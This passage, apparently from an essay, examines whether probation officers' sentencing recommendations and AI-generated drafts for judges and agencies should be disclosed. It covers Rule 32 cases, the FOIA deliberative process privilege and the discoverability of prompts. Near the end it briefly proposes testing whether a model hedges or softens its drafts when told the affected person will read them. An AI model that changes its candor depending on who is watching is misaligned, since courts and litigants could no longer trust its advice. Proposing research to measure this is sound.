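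The probation office in Washington opposed disclosure in Jeter's case but had changed its mind by 2017. It told the district's chief judge that it had found no evidence that routine disclosure endangered officers, and that openness might make them seem more independent. Prosecutors there had favored disclosure since at least 1995. The probation office's reversal weakens the argument for secrecy, because the officers whom secrecy is meant to protect no longer wanted it. Their view may not apply in Springfield, however, because when the court decided Jeter's case, the Washington office kept the officers who recommended sentences separate from those who supervised people afterwards.

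Jerry McIlwain, who had failed to report to a halfway house, asked to see the recommendation in his case, and both offices supported disclosure. The judge refused, as in every other case, because officers might be less candid if they had to answer to defense lawyers. The judge doubted that disclosure would have much effect in any one case but worried about the cumulative effect. McIlwain asked for a sentence of the four months he had already served and received eight months.

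Garland vacated the sentence. Rule 32 lets a judge withhold a recommendation "by order in a case", and the appeals court read this as requiring a reason specific to that case. Individual judges can therefore make little use of the candor argument, because it concerns what officers will write later and applies equally to every defendant. A district can still rely on it by adopting a local rule. The court called both positions on disclosure reasonable and didn't choose between them.

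Some probation officers are blunt even when the defendant is listening. At a 2025 hearing in Illinois, Shawn Pena and the prosecutors agreed that he should serve 14 months for violating the terms of his release from prison. His probation officer argued for 24 months, the maximum, and warned that "eventually somebody is going to get hurt". The judge imposed 24 months. Maldonado (2026), in *United States v. Shawn Pena*, rejected Pena's complaint that the officer had acted as a prosecutor. This is a single case, though, and an officer who held back in open court would be unlikely to prompt an appeal.

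### AI prompts and public records

The same argument underlies a legal doctrine called the *deliberative process privilege*. Anyone can request federal agencies' records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but the privilege lets an agency withhold documents that officials prepared before a decision was made and to help the agency reach its position.

The Supreme Court applied the privilege to drafts in *US Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed a rule on industrial cooling systems, which draw in water and can kill fish. Staff at two wildlife agencies drafted opinions concluding that the rule was likely to jeopardize endangered species. Their superiors never approved the drafts, the EPA changed the rule, and the final opinion found no jeopardy. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, asked for the drafts, but the Court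 held that the agencies could withhold them because they contained a preliminary view that the agencies had never treated as final. The Court held this even though the drafts were the staff's last opinions on that version of the rule. But it warned that an agency can't hide what is in effect a final decision by calling it a draft.

Agencies also lose the privilege if they can't connect a document to a decision. The D.C. Circuit (2022) refused to protect a Justice Department memo because the department hadn't tied it to deliberations about the relevant decision. The privilege doesn't cover plain facts either. *Court opinion issued May 6, 2026* (Blutstein, 2026) describes a ruling that let the Air Force withhold questions and advice about how to run an investigation, but not passages that merely recounted events.

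Under these rules, a US agency could probably withhold a machine's recommendation more easily than a machine's summary of someone's file. The agency might argue that choosing which facts to include in a summary is also a judgment. Courts also ask whether disclosure would cause foreseeable harm to an agency's deliberations. One court did so in August 2026 before letting agencies withhold recommendations in a report, according to Law.co's *National Public Radio, Inc. v. National Public Radio, Inc* (2026). An agency withholding a machine's advice would have to explain what that harm is.

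The Department of Housing and Urban Development has already claimed the privilege for AI. It withheld more than 100 documents about how a team from the Department of Government Efficiency used AI to find regulations to change or eliminate, arguing that the privilege covers prompts and what it called "deliberative AI input". According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, the department had no apparent precedent or Justice Department guidance for this. The claim is more plausible for prompts than for output, because an employee's question to a chatbot can reveal what the employee was considering.

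An official can also avoid disclosing an AI draft by reading it on screen and acting on it without saving anything. Under National Archives guidance, an agency hasn't necessarily "received" AI-generated text that stays on a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude. That changes if someone downloads or otherwise captures the text in an agency system and uses it for official purposes. Agencies can preserve part of the record by requiring staff to keep their prompts in the case file, which the guidance gives as an example.

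FOIA doesn't apply to courts, so nobody can use it to get a draft ruling from a judge's chambers. But a document written for a judge can become an agency record once an agency has a copy. A federal court treated presentence reports as agency records in *Am. First Legal Found. v. DOJ* (2025), with limits on who may see them.

Anyone can make a FOIA request and publish the result, while Rule 32 gives the report only to the defendant, the defense lawyer and the prosecutor. An agency worried about publicity could similarly show a machine's draft to the affected person without making it public.

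Affected people can't be sure their own prompts will stay private. K&L Gates' *Questions to AI Models May Be Discoverable* reports that in February 2026 a federal judge in New York held that a defendant's exchanges with a public AI platform weren't privileged, partly because the platform's privacy policy allowed it to collect them for training. By contrast, The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* describes a judge stopping a company from obtaining its former president's ChatGPT records. A court that expects its own prompts to stay confidential should check what its contract lets the vendor keep.

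### Whether a machine needs privacy to be frank

A language model has no career to protect and will never have to search a defendant's home. Most of Mills's reasons for secrecy therefore don't apply to it, but some do.

| Reason for keeping an officer's advice secret | Does it apply to a machine's draft? |
| --- | --- |
| The adviser may face threats | No |
| Disclosure may sour later supervision | Only if the supervising officer edits or signs the draft |
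| Confidential sources need protection | Yes, if the file identifies them |
| Replies take time | Yes |
| The judge may have to explain disagreeing | Yes |
| The judge's own thinking should stay private | Yes, if it appears in the prompt or shapes the draft |

The last row matters more for a machine than for a probation officer, who gathers information independently of the judge. In Schlegel's process, the prompt for the full draft contains the outcome and the judge's reasons. Even if the prompt were withheld, a memo on whether a particular witness lied would reveal that the judge had doubts about that witness. A judge who expected the parties to read such memos might stop asking for them.

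A court could avoid much of this by having the machine write a first memo from the filings alone, using the same instructions in every case, before the judge types anything. The memo would contain none of the judge's thinking, so the court could show it to the parties and keep the judge's later questions confidential. But the important material could then move into the private exchange, as it moved into the secret parts of presentence reports. A rule like Virginia's would stop the judge from relying on facts that the parties hadn't seen, but it wouldn't have helped Peterson, whose problem was a new interpretation of facts he already knew.

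Tjoflat's concern applies to machine drafts too. Mills quotes a California judge who found that defendants treated the officer's recommendation as a promise and stopped listening to the judge's own reasons. A litigant who had read a favorable machine draft might do the same, and might quote it on appeal. Some judges would then follow the draft to avoid the argument, so disclosure would have increased the machine's influence. A court could discourage this by putting a warning on the cover, as the Tucson court did.

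Disclosure could make a model's drafts less frank, even though the model faces no personal consequences for its advice. A vendor that expected angry litigants to read the drafts might train the model to hedge, or a court might instruct it not to question anyone's honesty. Researchers could measure this effect much more easily than the caution of probation officers. They could give a model the same 100 case files twice, telling it in one run that the affected person would read the draft. Judges who didn't know which drafts came from which run could then compare their usefulness and errors.

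The people who use the machine are harder to test. Dutch immigration officers recorded their discussions less often when applicants could read them, and judges might likewise keep AI drafts out of the file. Software that automatically saved every draft, with the time the judge opened it, would prevent this inside the official system. But a judge who disliked being logged could use a private chatbot instead, and litigants would then know less than they did before the court started disclosing drafts.

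Other judges might stop using the tool. How much that matters depends on whether the drafts improve decisions. In Dane County, the judge's decisions were about as accurate without the machine's recommendation as with it.
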